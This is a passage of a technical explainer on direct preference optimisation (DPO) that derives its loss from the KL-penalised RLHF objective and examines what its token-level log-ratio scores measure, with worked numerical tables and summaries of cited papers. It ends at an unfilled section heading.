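# Direct preference optimisation: what its token-likelihood score measures and where it departs from judged quality

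## What is direct preference optimisation, and where does its loss come from?

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons between answers. Each training example has a prompt, two answers, and a label showing which answer someone preferred. Training aims to make the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one, with changes in probability measured against a frozen copy of the model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proposed the method in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler way to achieve the goal of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the technique behind the first ChatGPT. RLHF needs a second model to grade answers and a reinforcement-learning loop.

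DPO's simplicity attracted users. In *Lecture 6* of an online course on RLHF, Nathan Lambert recalls that many groups were struggling to reproduce RLHF in the open when the DPO paper came out in May 2023, and that it took until about the autumn to find data and settings that made DPO work. Several open models from 2025 used DPO or a variant, including Olmo 3, SmolLM 3, NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 and Liquid AI's LFM2. Lambert thinks DPO leads to a solid model but not the best one, and that most laboratories now have the resources for methods that could produce better models. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) sorts the many variants by data, learning set-up, the constraint that ties the model to its starting point, and model properties such as a bias towards length.

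DPO computes an answer's grade from the probabilities that the trained model and its frozen copy assign to the answer's words, rather than using a separate grading model.

### Tokens and the probability of an answer

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "learning", which can be a single token but is more often split into "learn" and "-ing". The vocabulary is finite; Meta's Llama 3 has about 128,000 tokens. Given a prompt and the answer so far, the model outputs a probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. To write an answer, a program picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again.

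The probability of a whole answer follows from the product rule. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y$ for the answer, and $y_1, \dots, y_m$ for the answer's tokens. Then

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \pi(y_1 \mid x)\cdot \pi(y_2 \mid x, y_1)\cdots \pi(y_m \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{m-1}).$$

If an answer has three tokens, with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, its probability is the product of the three, 0.36. An answer of 200 tokens, each with probability 0.5, has a probability of about $6 \times 10^{-61}$, so researchers work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. The symbol $\pi$ stands for "policy", a term from reinforcement learning that here means the language model seen as a probability distribution over answers to a prompt.

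### Preference pairs and explicit reward models

In a sample pair from Zeng and colleagues, a student asks how to reply to a professor's email about a late assignment. The preferred answer recommends politely acknowledging the delay and giving a reasonable explanation, and it includes a draft. The rejected answer tells the student to say they were busy, since professors have to deal with it. The label records only which answer was preferred, with no score or reason. People labelled the early datasets, but according to Lambert, most modern DPO training uses labels from a strong language model.

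Getting from choices to numbers takes a theory of choice, and nearly all of this literature uses the one that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. In the Bradley-Terry model every answer has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$, and the chance that a judge prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

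Equal rewards give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Suppose the judge perceives each answer's reward with some random error and picks the answer whose reward looks higher. Zeng and colleagues note that this exact formula follows if the errors are independent draws from a standard Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with a longer right tail).

The model makes the log-odds of a preference equal to the difference between two rewards, so for any three answers, the differences from A to B, B to C and C back to A must sum to zero. Suppose judges prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time. Each preference implies a reward gap of about 1, so the gap between A and C must be about 2, and the model predicts that judges prefer A to C 88% of the time. If they do so only 73% of the time, no set of rewards reproduces all three percentages, even though the judges' ordering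 is consistent. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, measured this kind of misfit and proved that a larger network does not remove the error it causes. The restriction comes from scoring each answer with a single number, so it applies to a separately trained reward model as well as to DPO.

Such a separate model, an explicit reward model, usually starts life as a language model. Engineers add a layer on top that outputs one number for a prompt and a complete answer, and train it on preference pairs. With $y_w$ for the preferred answer and $y_l$ for the rejected one ("winner" and "loser"), the loss for one pair is

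$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big),$$

which is small when the reward model puts the preferred answer well ahead.

RLHF puts the reward model to work in three phases. Engineers fine-tune a language model on good example answers, then train the reward model on comparisons, then let the language model write answers and adjust it towards those that score well, typically with an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation. The last phase carries a penalty for straying from the starting model, the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The quantity to maximise, for a given prompt, is

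$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

The left-hand term is the average reward of the answers the policy writes. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average over those same answers of $\log \pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as their probabilities diverge. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for this penalty: a reward model is accurate only on answers like those it was trained on, and a policy trained without the penalty can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. The constant $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

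### Deriving the loss

The derivation starts from that objective and asks which policy maximises it. Writing out the divergence puts everything under one average:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right].$$

Dividing by $-\beta$ turns the maximum into a minimum, and since $r/\beta = \log e^{r/\beta}$, the reward can join the reference probability inside one logarithm. Write $u(x,y)$ for the reference probability of an answer multiplied by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. The problem becomes

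$$\min_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log u(x,y)\big].$$

This is almost a KL divergence between $\pi$ and $u$. The obstacle is that $u$, summed over all answers, does not come to 1. Call the sum $Z(x)$, and divide by it to get a proper distribution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

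The quantity to minimise is now $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. The policy does not affect $Z(x)$, and by Gibbs' inequality a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when its two distributions are identical. So the best policy is $\pi^*$, which is the reference policy with each answer's probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and the results rescaled to sum to 1.

A made-up world with three possible answers shows the effect.

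| Answer | Reward | Reference probability | Optimum, β = 1 | Optimum, β = 0.5 | β × log-ratio, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.07 | −0.77 |
| B | 1 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| C | 2 | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.66 | 1.23 |

Halving $\beta$ loosens the tie to the reference policy, and the answer with the highest reward takes over. (Rafailov and colleagues tried values of $\beta$ from 0.05 to 5 in one of their experiments.)

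For a real language model nobody can compute $\pi^*$ this way, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer. With Llama 3's vocabulary there are about $10^{51}$ token sequences of length ten. RLHF gets around the problem by sampling and adjusting, over and over. Rafailov and colleagues got around it by reading the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

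The reward is $\beta$ times the log-ratio of the answer, plus a term, $\beta \log Z(x)$, that depends on the prompt alone. This term still contains the intractable sum, but it cancels because the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. Each entry in the last column of the table is below the true reward by the same 0.77, which is $\log Z$ for this example, so the gaps between answers are exactly 1, as they are for the true rewards.

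What remains is an expression for the probability of a human preference that contains policies and no reward. Putting the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in place of $\pi^*$ gives every answer a score, $\beta$ times its log-ratio:

$$s_\theta(x,y) = \beta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \beta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x).$$

This score is the implicit reward. Fitting it to the labels by maximum likelihood yields the DPO loss for one pair:

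$$-\log \sigma\big(s_\theta(x,y_w) - s_\theta(x,y_l)\big).$$

The DPO loss is the reward model's loss with the implicit reward in place of the explicit one, and the difference inside the brackets is the margin. At the start of training, the policy and the reference policy are usually the same model, so every margin is zero and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. The loss falls to 0.31 at a margin of 1 and to 0.05 at a margin of 3. Wills and colleagues describe the procedure as ordinary logistic prediction of which of two answers the labeller chose, with the margin as the predicted log-odds.

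The loss takes four lines of code, which Lambert prints on a slide. For each pair, the inputs are four log-probabilities, those of the preferred and the rejected answer under the policy and under the reference policy. Because the reference policy never changes, its two log-probabilities can be cached.

Dividing $\pi^*$ for one answer by $\pi^*$ for another and taking the logarithm shows that the log-odds between two answers at the optimum equal their log-odds under the reference policy plus the reward gap divided by $\beta$. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) centre their analysis on this relation in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*. In the table, C has a higher reward than B, but at $\beta = 1$ the optimum still makes B more probable because the reference policy gave B three times C's probability. Yang and colleagues argue that DPO's derivation tacitly assumes this never happens.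 The algebra above does not need that assumption, since every line holds whichever answer ends up more probable, and the optimum of RLHF can also make the lower-reward answer more probable. But the relation does mean that a correct margin does not guarantee that the model is more likely to write the preferred answer than the other one.

### Which rewards the loss can express

Rafailov and colleagues proved that replacing a free-standing reward with a log-ratio does not limit what can be learned from comparisons, even though probabilities must sum to 1 and rewards have no such constraint.

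The proof treats two reward functions as equivalent if their difference depends only on the prompt, that is, if $r(x,y) - r'(x,y) = f(x)$ for some function $f$. For example, rewards of 0, 1 and 2 for three answers to a prompt are equivalent to rewards of 10, 11 and 12, and the shift may differ for another prompt. Equivalent rewards predict the same preferences because the shift cancels in every comparison, so preference data cannot be used to distinguish them. They also lead to the same optimal policy under the KL-penalised objective, because adding a constant to every answer's reward favours none of them.

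The theorem has two conditions: the reference policy gives every answer a probability above zero, and $\beta$ is above zero. Then every class of equivalent rewards contains one that has the form

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

for some policy $\pi$. The proof is short. Take any reward in the class, form its optimal policy, and subtract $\beta \log Z(x)$. The subtraction depends only on the prompt, so the result stays in the class, and by the backwards formula it equals $\beta$ times the log-ratio. There is also only one such reward per class. If two of them differed by $f(x)$, one policy would equal the other multiplied by $e^{f(x)/\beta}$. Both sum to 1, so the multiplier is 1 and $f(x)$ is zero.

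The "some policy" in the theorem can be any distribution over answers. A network has far fewer adjustable parameters than there are combinations of prompt and answer, so it cannot represent every such distribution. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) showed in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* that when the network cannot represent the true reward, DPO finds the implicit reward that best fits the preference probabilities among those the network can represent, with each pair weighted by how often it occurs in the data. The result then depends on which pairs the data collectors included.

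Their example has three answers with true rewards 2, 3 and 1, and a policy with one parameter, which can raise the probability of the reward-2 answer only by lowering that of the reward-3 answer. If most of the data compares the reward-2 answer with the reward-1 answer, DPO moves the parameter in the wrong direction. The best answer loses probability and the average reward falls below its starting value, even with unlimited data and labels that follow Bradley-Terry exactly. In their analysis, RLHF with the same policy never lowers the average reward. A one-parameter policy is much simpler than a language model, and the argument assumes a large $\beta$, so the example shows that the failure is possible but not how common it is. It also shows a limit of the theorem, which guarantees that a suitable policy exists but not that training a particular network will find it.

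### Preferences about meaning

The person who rejected the brusque advice about the professor was judging what it said and how well it said it. This is a semantic preference, and it should not change when the response is reworded without changing its meaning. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) gives the example of "France's capital is Paris" and "Paris is France's capital". The token sequences differ, and a language model will generally give them different probabilities, but someone asking for the capital of France has no reason to grade them differently.

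Kuhn and colleagues also test whether two answers mean the same thing by checking whether each entails the other, given the question. The question is needed because "Paris" on its own asserts nothing, but as a reply to the question it is equivalent to the full sentence. They automated the test with a small classifier, which matched hand labels in 92.7% of cases on one question-answering dataset and 95.5% on another.

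Judged quality depends on style as well as meaning, so a judge may fairly mark down a rewording that keeps the meaning but spoils the style. To allow for this, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) built *reWordBench*, a test set for reward models that changes both answers in a pair in the same way and checks whether the ranking holds. In their account, an ideal reward model gives similar scores to inputs with the same meaning. The leading explicit reward models of early 2025 often failed the check, and on mathematics problems, changing only the answer format could cut the share of correctly ranked pairs from above 95% to 73%. Using a separate reward model therefore does not guarantee that answers are scored by meaning either.

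By the theorem, DPO's implicit reward can express a grader that scores only meaning, since such a grader is a reward function like any other. If the grader gives two phrasings the same reward, the optimal policy multiplies their reference probabilities by the same factor. For example, suppose the reference policy gives "France's capital is Paris" a probability of 0.02 and "Paris is France's capital" a probability of 0.001. A policy that doubles both gives them equal implicit rewards, even though their probabilities are now 0.04 and 0.002.

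But a training pair contains only one phrasing of each answer, and no term in the loss refers to any other. Whether the reversed sentence's score changes along with that of the sentence in the data depends on how the network generalises, and there is reason to doubt that it does. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) finds that how a training step changes the implicit reward of other answers depends on the specific tokens involved. For an explicit reward model, the change depends on the network's internal representations, which often encode meaning.

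For each pair of answers, the loss is computed from four sums of token log-probabilities and a label from a person who considered what the answers meant. The question is how closely a score built from those sums can follow that person's judgement.

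## What does DPO's score measure, token by token?

By the product rule, the log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. This holds for the policy and for the reference policy, so subtracting one sum from the other leaves a log-ratio for each token:

$$\rho_t = \log \frac{p_t}{q_t}, \qquad p_t = \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens that come before $y_t$, and $q_t$ is the probability that the reference policy gives $y_t$ at the same point. A log-ratio of 0 means that the two models give the token the same probability at that point in the answer. A log-ratio of +0.5 means that the policy makes it 1.65 times as probable, and −1 means that the policy gives it only 37% of its reference probability. The implicit reward of an answer is $\beta$ times the sum of its log-ratios, and the margin is the difference between two such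 sums:

$$M = \beta \sum_{t} \rho_t^{\,w} \;-\; \beta \sum_{t} \rho_t^{\,l}.$$

Each sum runs over a whole answer, so the two sums may have different numbers of terms. All terms count equally, whether the token is a comma or the name of a city. If both answers open with the same words, the log-ratios of those words are identical and cancel. After the answers diverge, the same word can have a different log-ratio in each, because the words before it differ.

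Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and each answer has three tokens.

| Answer | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Sum | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred | +0.5 | −0.2 | +0.1 | +0.4 | +0.04 |
| Rejected | −1.0 | −0.3 | +0.1 | −1.2 | −0.12 |

The margin is 0.16 and the loss is $-\log \sigma(0.16)$, about 0.616, slightly below its starting value of 0.693. The policy makes the preferred answer about 1.5 times as probable as the reference policy does, and the rejected answer 30% as probable.

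Now lower both sums by 5. Each answer becomes about 148 times less probable, and the preferred answer keeps only 1% of its reference probability. The implicit rewards are now −0.46 and −0.62. Their difference is still 0.16, so the loss is still 0.616. Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, call this "likelihood underdetermination". The lost probability has to go to other answers, since the total is always 1, but the loss for this pair is the same whichever answers receive it. (Joint falls are common in practice, partly because the average log-ratio over the reference policy's own answers can never be above zero.)

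DPO leaves the two answers in a labelled pair free to gain or lose probability together because a dataset contains so few of the possible answers. Guo and colleagues prove that the DPO loss, averaged over pairs drawn from all possible answers, has the same gradient as a sum of two terms. One term raises or lowers each answer's log-probability according to how often judges prefer it to other answers. The other is a regulariser, which is zero only when every answer has the same implicit reward, meaning the policy equals the reference policy. Ordinary DPO computes the regulariser on the labelled answers alone, so shifting both log-probabilities in a pair by the same amount does not change it. If it were computed over all answers, it would also include those that gain probability when a labelled pair loses it.

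With the full regulariser, the optimum (if one exists) gives all unlabelled answers the same ratio of policy probability to reference probability. Answers that win most of their comparisons have a higher ratio, and answers that lose most have a lower one. These ratios average to 1 under the reference policy, so the highest must be above 1. The preferred answer must therefore gain probability when there is only one labelled pair. To avoid summing over all answers, Guo and colleagues treat the unlabelled ones as a single group, whose probability is 1 minus the total probability of the labelled answers.

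### The gradient

Training changes the network's parameters in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, which is the opposite of the gradient. For one pair, the gradient is

$$-\beta\,\sigma(-M)\left[\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t^w \mid x, y_{<t}^w) - \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t^l \mid x, y_{<t}^l)\right].$$

A training step therefore pushes up the probability of every token in the preferred answer and pushes down the probability of every token in the rejected one. The reference policy never changes, so it does not appear inside the brackets and affects the step only through $M$.

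The factor $\sigma(-M)$ is the probability that the current margin assigns to the wrong label. It is 0.5 at the start of training and 0.46 in the worked example. At a margin of 3 it is 0.05, and at a margin of −3 it is 0.95, so training concentrates on the pairs that the implicit reward ranks wrongly. In the original DPO paper, Rafailov and colleagues report that the language model can degenerate if this factor is removed. A log-probability has no lower limit, and without the factor, training would keep lowering a rejected answer's log-probability just as strongly even when that answer was already far behind.

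The factor has one value for the whole pair, so the word that decided the judge's choice gets the same factor as the words around it. Their probabilities can still change by different amounts, because a token that is already almost certain has little room to rise. The factor also depends only on the margin. Guo and colleagues point out that once the margin is wide, the loss does not push the model to restore probability that both answers have lost.

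A wide margin can come from very small changes in each token's probability. At $\beta = 0.1$, a margin of 3 requires the two sums to differ by 30, so the odds between the two answers have changed by a factor of about $10^{13}$. If each answer has 200 tokens, this happens when every token of the preferred answer becomes 8% more probable and every token of the rejected answer becomes 7% less probable. The loss would be the same if a few decisive words accounted for the whole difference.

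### A token's log-ratio as an advantage

The original derivation of DPO treats an answer as one choice among all possible answers, so it gives no meaning to a single token's term in the sum. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) supplies that meaning by deriving the loss again, treating the answer as a series of choices. A state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, and an action is the choice of the next token, which is appended to form the next state. Each action can earn a reward, but in ordinary RLHF the reward model grades only complete answers, so its reward arrives with the final token.

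Write $h_t$ for the state before token $y_t$. The value of a state, $V^*(h_t)$, is the total future reward that the best policy can expect from there, after the penalty for straying from the reference policy. $Q^*(h_t, y_t)$ is the corresponding total for a policy that writes $y_t$ now and continues in the best way. The Bellman equation connects them:

$$Q^*(h_t, y_t) = r(h_t, y_t) + \beta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid h_t) + V^*(h_{t+1}),$$

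with $V^* = 0$ once the answer has ended. The middle term is the reference policy's part of the penalty. At each state the best policy has the same exponential form as the best policy over whole answers:

$$\pi^*(y_t \mid h_t) = e^{(Q^*(h_t, y_t) - V^*(h_t))/\beta}, \qquad V^*(h_t) = \beta \log \sum_{y} e^{Q^*(h_t, y)/\beta}.$$

Taking the logarithm gives $\beta \log \pi^* = Q^* - V^*$. Substituting the Bellman equation for $Q^*$ and moving the reference term to the left gives

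$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_t \mid h_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid h_t)} = r(h_t, y_t) + V^*(h_{t+1}) - V^*(h_t).$$

The right-hand side is the token's immediate reward plus the change in expected future value. Reinforcement learning researchers call this sum an advantage.

Adding up the equation over an answer makes almost everything cancel. $V^*(h_2)$ enters with a plus sign at the first token and a minus sign at the second, and so on down the answer, until only the ends are left:

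$$\sum_t \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_t \mid h_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid h_t)} = \sum_t r(h_t, y_t) - V^*(h_1).$$

The starting value $V^*(h_1)$ depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when the loss compares two answers to the same prompt, leaving the DPO loss. It equals the term $\beta \log Z(x)$ in the whole-answer derivation, which cancels for the same reason.

A token's advantage differs from its own contribution to quality. Suppose $\beta = 1$ and the prompt asks for the capital of Australia, with a reward of 1 for "Canberra" and 0 for any other answer. "Canberra" consists of the tokens "Can" and "berra". The reference policy begins with "Can" half the time and answers "Sydney" the other half. In the first case below, it always follows "Can" with "berra". In the second, it follows "Can" with "berra" half the time and writes "Cannot say" the rest.

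| β × log-ratio under the best policy | "berra" always follows "Can" | "berra" follows half the time |
|---|---|---|
| "Can" | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| "berra" | 0 | 0.38 |
| "Canberra", total | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| "Sydney" | −0.62 | −0.36 |

In both cases, the answer and its reward are the same, and "Canberra" beats "Sydney" by exactly 1. But the log-ratio for "berra" goes from 0 to 0.38 because the reference policy might have written something else at that point. When a token has no possible alternative, its log-ratio is zero, however much it matters to the meaning.

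Preference data also cannot show which token earned an answer its reward. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues treat two token-level rewards as equivalent if they differ only by $\Phi(h_{t+1}) - \Phi(h_t)$ for some function $\Phi$ of the state. These differences telescope over a whole answer too, so equivalent rewards predict the same preferences and have the same best policy. For example, moving the reward in the first column of the table from "berra" to "Can" would leave every number unchanged.

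Comparing the fifth token of one answer with the fifth token of another is also misleading. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) show in *TokenRatio* that the comparison needs a correction for the values of the two states. If the preferred answer is already in a much better position after four tokens, part of its lead comes from the earlier text. Their training method estimates the correction with a small extra network and compares the two answers token by token. DPO needs no correction because it compares only complete sums, in which the intermediate values cancel.

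All of this describes the best policy for a given reward. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues also prove, under mild assumptions, that each set of $Q$ values corresponds to exactly one token-level reward. Any language model is therefore optimal for some reward, though not necessarily the one the judges had in mind. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (2024) shows that, for a policy built from imperfect value estimates, an answer's score equals its true reward, minus the starting value, plus one error term per token for how far the estimates violate the Bellman equation.

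A related identity holds for any pair of language models, whatever loss trained them. Take an unfinished answer and consider all the ways in which the reference policy might complete it. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, prove that

$$\beta \sum_{i \le t} \rho_i = \beta \log \, \mathbb{E}_{\text{completions}}\left[e^{s_\theta(x,y)/\beta}\right],$$

where $s_\theta$ is the implicit reward of the completed answer. The right-hand side is a kind of average that favours high values. It lies between the mean implicit reward of the completions and the highest one, and approaches the highest as $\beta$ shrinks. Writing another token updates this forecast, and $\beta$ times the token's log-ratio is the size of the update. But what it forecasts is the implicit reward. A model that had learned to favour flattery would satisfy the identity as exactly as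 one that had learned to favour accuracy.

The token-level theory predicts that a search for probable text should also find well-rewarded text. By the same cancellation, ranking partial answers by their log-probability under the best policy amounts to ranking them by the reward so far, their reference log-probability and their expected future value. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues tested a DPO-trained summariser with beam search, which keeps several of the most probable partial answers at each step. With five beams, its win rate against the dataset's preferred summaries rose by 10–15%, as judged by GPT-4 on 256 test prompts, which supports the theory. With more beams, the summaries became extremely long and the win rate fell, because the search found text that the implicit reward overrates.

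### Can the log-ratios locate a mistake?

Credit assignment means tracing an overall grade back to the steps that earned it. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues looked for it in the open model Pythia 2.8B after DPO training on summaries of Reddit posts. The correct summary of one post, about a job interview, mentioned a salary offer of 38k and an entry-level position. The researchers changed the offer to 250k and the job to a management position, then coloured each token in both versions by its log-ratio. The altered words stood out, even the second error, which came after the first, and the colours of the other tokens barely changed.

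Reading the log-ratio as an advantage explains this pattern. The false salary lowers the expected reward at once, and the words after it are measured against that lower value. A word that merely continues an error smoothly should therefore have a log-ratio near zero, even though the statement is false.

The demonstration is weak evidence about DPO in general, because it consists of a few coloured examples from one small model, with errors the researchers planted and no count of how often the colours were right. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues call their observations qualitative and ask for a larger study. *Bridging and Modeling Correlations in Pairwise Data for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) gives one less favourable example, from UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset. DPO scored all the tokens in the pair nearly uniformly, although several wrong tokens in the rejected answer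 did score lower.

*DPO Meets PPO* (2024) proposes rewarding each token by its log-ratio in reinforcement learning, instead of giving one reward at the end. Yuan and colleagues trained models on 33,000 mathematics problems with eight solutions each, using DPO and several other losses. They then scored each step of a new solution by its log-ratios and ranked solutions by their lowest-scoring step. With less than 1/38 of the training data, this beat their version of Math-Shepherd, which grades a step by sampling many continuations from it. The step scores are therefore useful, at least for choosing between complete solutions.

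Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, tested the harder task of finding the faulty step. They argue that training on complete answers leaves local scores "weakly identified", since many ways of dividing a total among the tokens fit the same labels. For comparison, they trained a second kind of model that also scores text by log-ratios, but they applied its loss to every unfinished solution, using the solution's eventual success or failure as the target. The table gives two results for each method. Best-of-N accuracy is the percentage of problems for which the scorer picks a correct solution from 4, 16 or 64 candidates, averaged over two mathematics benchmarks. Error-finding is the F1 score, out of 100, on ProcessBench, a test of finding the first error in a solution.

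| Base model | Best-of-N, DPO | Best-of-N, trained on every prefix | Error-finding, DPO | Error-finding, trained on every prefix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 26.3 | 28.1 | 27.8 | 39.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 46.7 | 46.8 | 42.4 | 45.6 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 7.7 | 8.6 | 27.5 | 34.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 19.9 | 20.7 | 31.9 | 38.3 |

The two methods are less than 2 points apart at ranking whole solutions and between 3 and 11 points apart at finding the error. Both use log-ratios, so the form of the score does not explain the gap. Some of the gap may come from formatting, since the ProcessBench solutions look different from those in the training data and DPO's scores may have transferred less well. Still, this comparison is far better evidence than coloured summaries, and it suggests that a DPO-trained model can rank answers competently while its token scores are a poor guide to what is wrong with them.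 The token scores also change during training. *Se-DPO* (2026) finds that the ranking of tokens by the size of their implicit reward gradually approaches its final order, but that the top fifth of tokens at earlier checkpoints has only limited overlap with the final top fifth.

### The log-ratio as evidence

The advantage reading starts from a reward and explains the log-ratio in terms of it. In *Differential Information*, Won, Lee and colleagues (2025) instead ask what preferences would have to contain for the log-ratio to be the right score.

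Won and colleagues use Bayes' rule, treating the reference policy as a prior distribution over answers and updating it on a fact $X$ about the answer, such as that it is safe or mathematically correct. Whether $X$ holds must depend only on the text, not on which model wrote it. The updated distribution is then proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,P(X \mid y)$, so the ratio of the new probability to the old is proportional to $P(X \mid y)$ and measures how strongly an answer's text supports $X$. They rescale these ratios to sum to 1 and call the result the differential information distribution, which describes what has to change to turn the reference policy into a target policy.

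The differential information distribution differs from the target policy. In the earlier example of three answers with rewards 0, 1 and 2, it gives the answers probabilities of about 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67 at $\beta = 1$. Scoring by the log-ratio ranks the third answer first, as the rewards do, whereas scoring by the policy's log-probability alone would rank the second first.

Won and colleagues then describe a way of collecting data for which the log-ratio is exactly right. Draw each preferred answer from the reference policy and each rejected answer from some other policy, $\pi_l$. Given two answers $y_1$ and $y_2$, the odds that $y_1$ is the preferred one are

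$$\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)\,\pi_l(y_2)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)\,\pi_l(y_1)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)/\pi_l(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)/\pi_l(y_2)}.$$

Suppose also that $\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_l$ is proportional to $(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})^\beta$, where $\pi_l$ is the distribution the rejected answers come from and $\pi^*$ is the target. Up to a constant, an answer's log-probability then changes $\beta$ times as much from $\pi_l$ to the reference policy as from the reference policy to the target. The log-odds of a preference equal the difference in $\beta \log (\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ between the two answers. Won and colleagues prove that $\beta \log (\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ is then the only reward, up to a constant, with which preference training recovers the target.

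The theorem makes strong assumptions: the data must cover the whole space of answers, and the power law must hold. The proof also treats the label as a record of which policy produced an answer, and a judge who compares two answers on their merits may not produce labels that follow this pattern. The later version of the paper, *Differential Information Distribution* (2025), adds results on training dynamics, but the justification still depends on what the preferences encode.

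In a simulation that satisfied the conditions by construction, Won and colleagues found that DPO recovered the target more closely than four alternative losses. This confirms the mathematics but not that real preferences fit the theory. To test that, they trained Mistral 7B on two instruction-following datasets, UltraFeedback and Magpie-Pro, using two versions of the loss. One used the log-ratio, and the other used $\beta \log \pi$ with no reference policy, which would be the right score if preferences directly encoded the target. They tried four values of $\beta$, and an explicit reward model with 27 billion parameters scored the log-ratio version higher. Won and colleagues conclude that the datasets encode the change from reference to target. The result also has a simpler explanation. The log-ratio version multiplies what it learns from preferences by the probabilities of an already competent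 model, which could improve its answers even if the power law is false.

The account also distinguishes kinds of preference by how widely the differential information is spread over answers, which Won and colleagues measure by entropy. They estimate this entropy at 464 to 696 nats for UltraFeedback, depending on $\beta$, compared with 375 for the reference policy. They argue informally that preferences about many things at once, such as style, helpfulness and safety, have high entropy and flatten the policy, while preferences about factual correctness have low entropy and sharpen it. To test this, they built a variant of DPO that raises the probability of preferred answers but not of rejected ones. On one dataset, the variant won 24.0% of comparisons on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of open-ended requests, compared with 25.4% to 30.0% for ordinary DPO. It did better than ordinary DPO across eight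 question-answering benchmarks, where correctness matters more than writing quality.

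## Does a lower loss make the preferred answer the more probable one?

A lower DPO loss can still leave the preferred answer less probable than the rejected one. The loss falls when the margin widens, and the margin compares how much each answer's probability has changed from the reference policy. Suppose the reference policy makes the rejected answer 1,000 times as probable as the preferred one, and training cuts that to 10 times. The odds have improved a hundredfold, so the loss has fallen, but the model is still ten times as likely to write the rejected answer.

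This pair counts as a success under reward accuracy, the share of pairs in which the preferred answer gets the higher implicit reward. (Wills and colleagues also give half credit when the odds have not changed.) Ranking accuracy is the share of pairs in which the policy gives the preferred answer the higher probability, so the same pair counts as a failure. In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) consider ranking accuracy more important in practice, since users sample from the policy and not from its ratio to the reference policy.

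They do not recommend it as a measure of a model's quality, though, and an example from HH-RLHF, a dataset of conversations in which crowdworkers chose between two replies, shows why. A user says they will look up reviews of VPN services. The preferred answer is a long paragraph of advice on choosing a VPN, and the rejected answer is "You're welcome." Their reference policy, a version of Pythia 2.8B, gives the short reply a log-probability 458 nats higher. (A nat is one unit of natural logarithm, so a gap of 20 nats makes one answer $e^{20}$, or about 485 million, times as probable as the other.) The same advice could be written in an enormous number of similar ways, so any exact wording has a tiny probability even in a model that nearly always gives good advice.

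### The odds at the optimum

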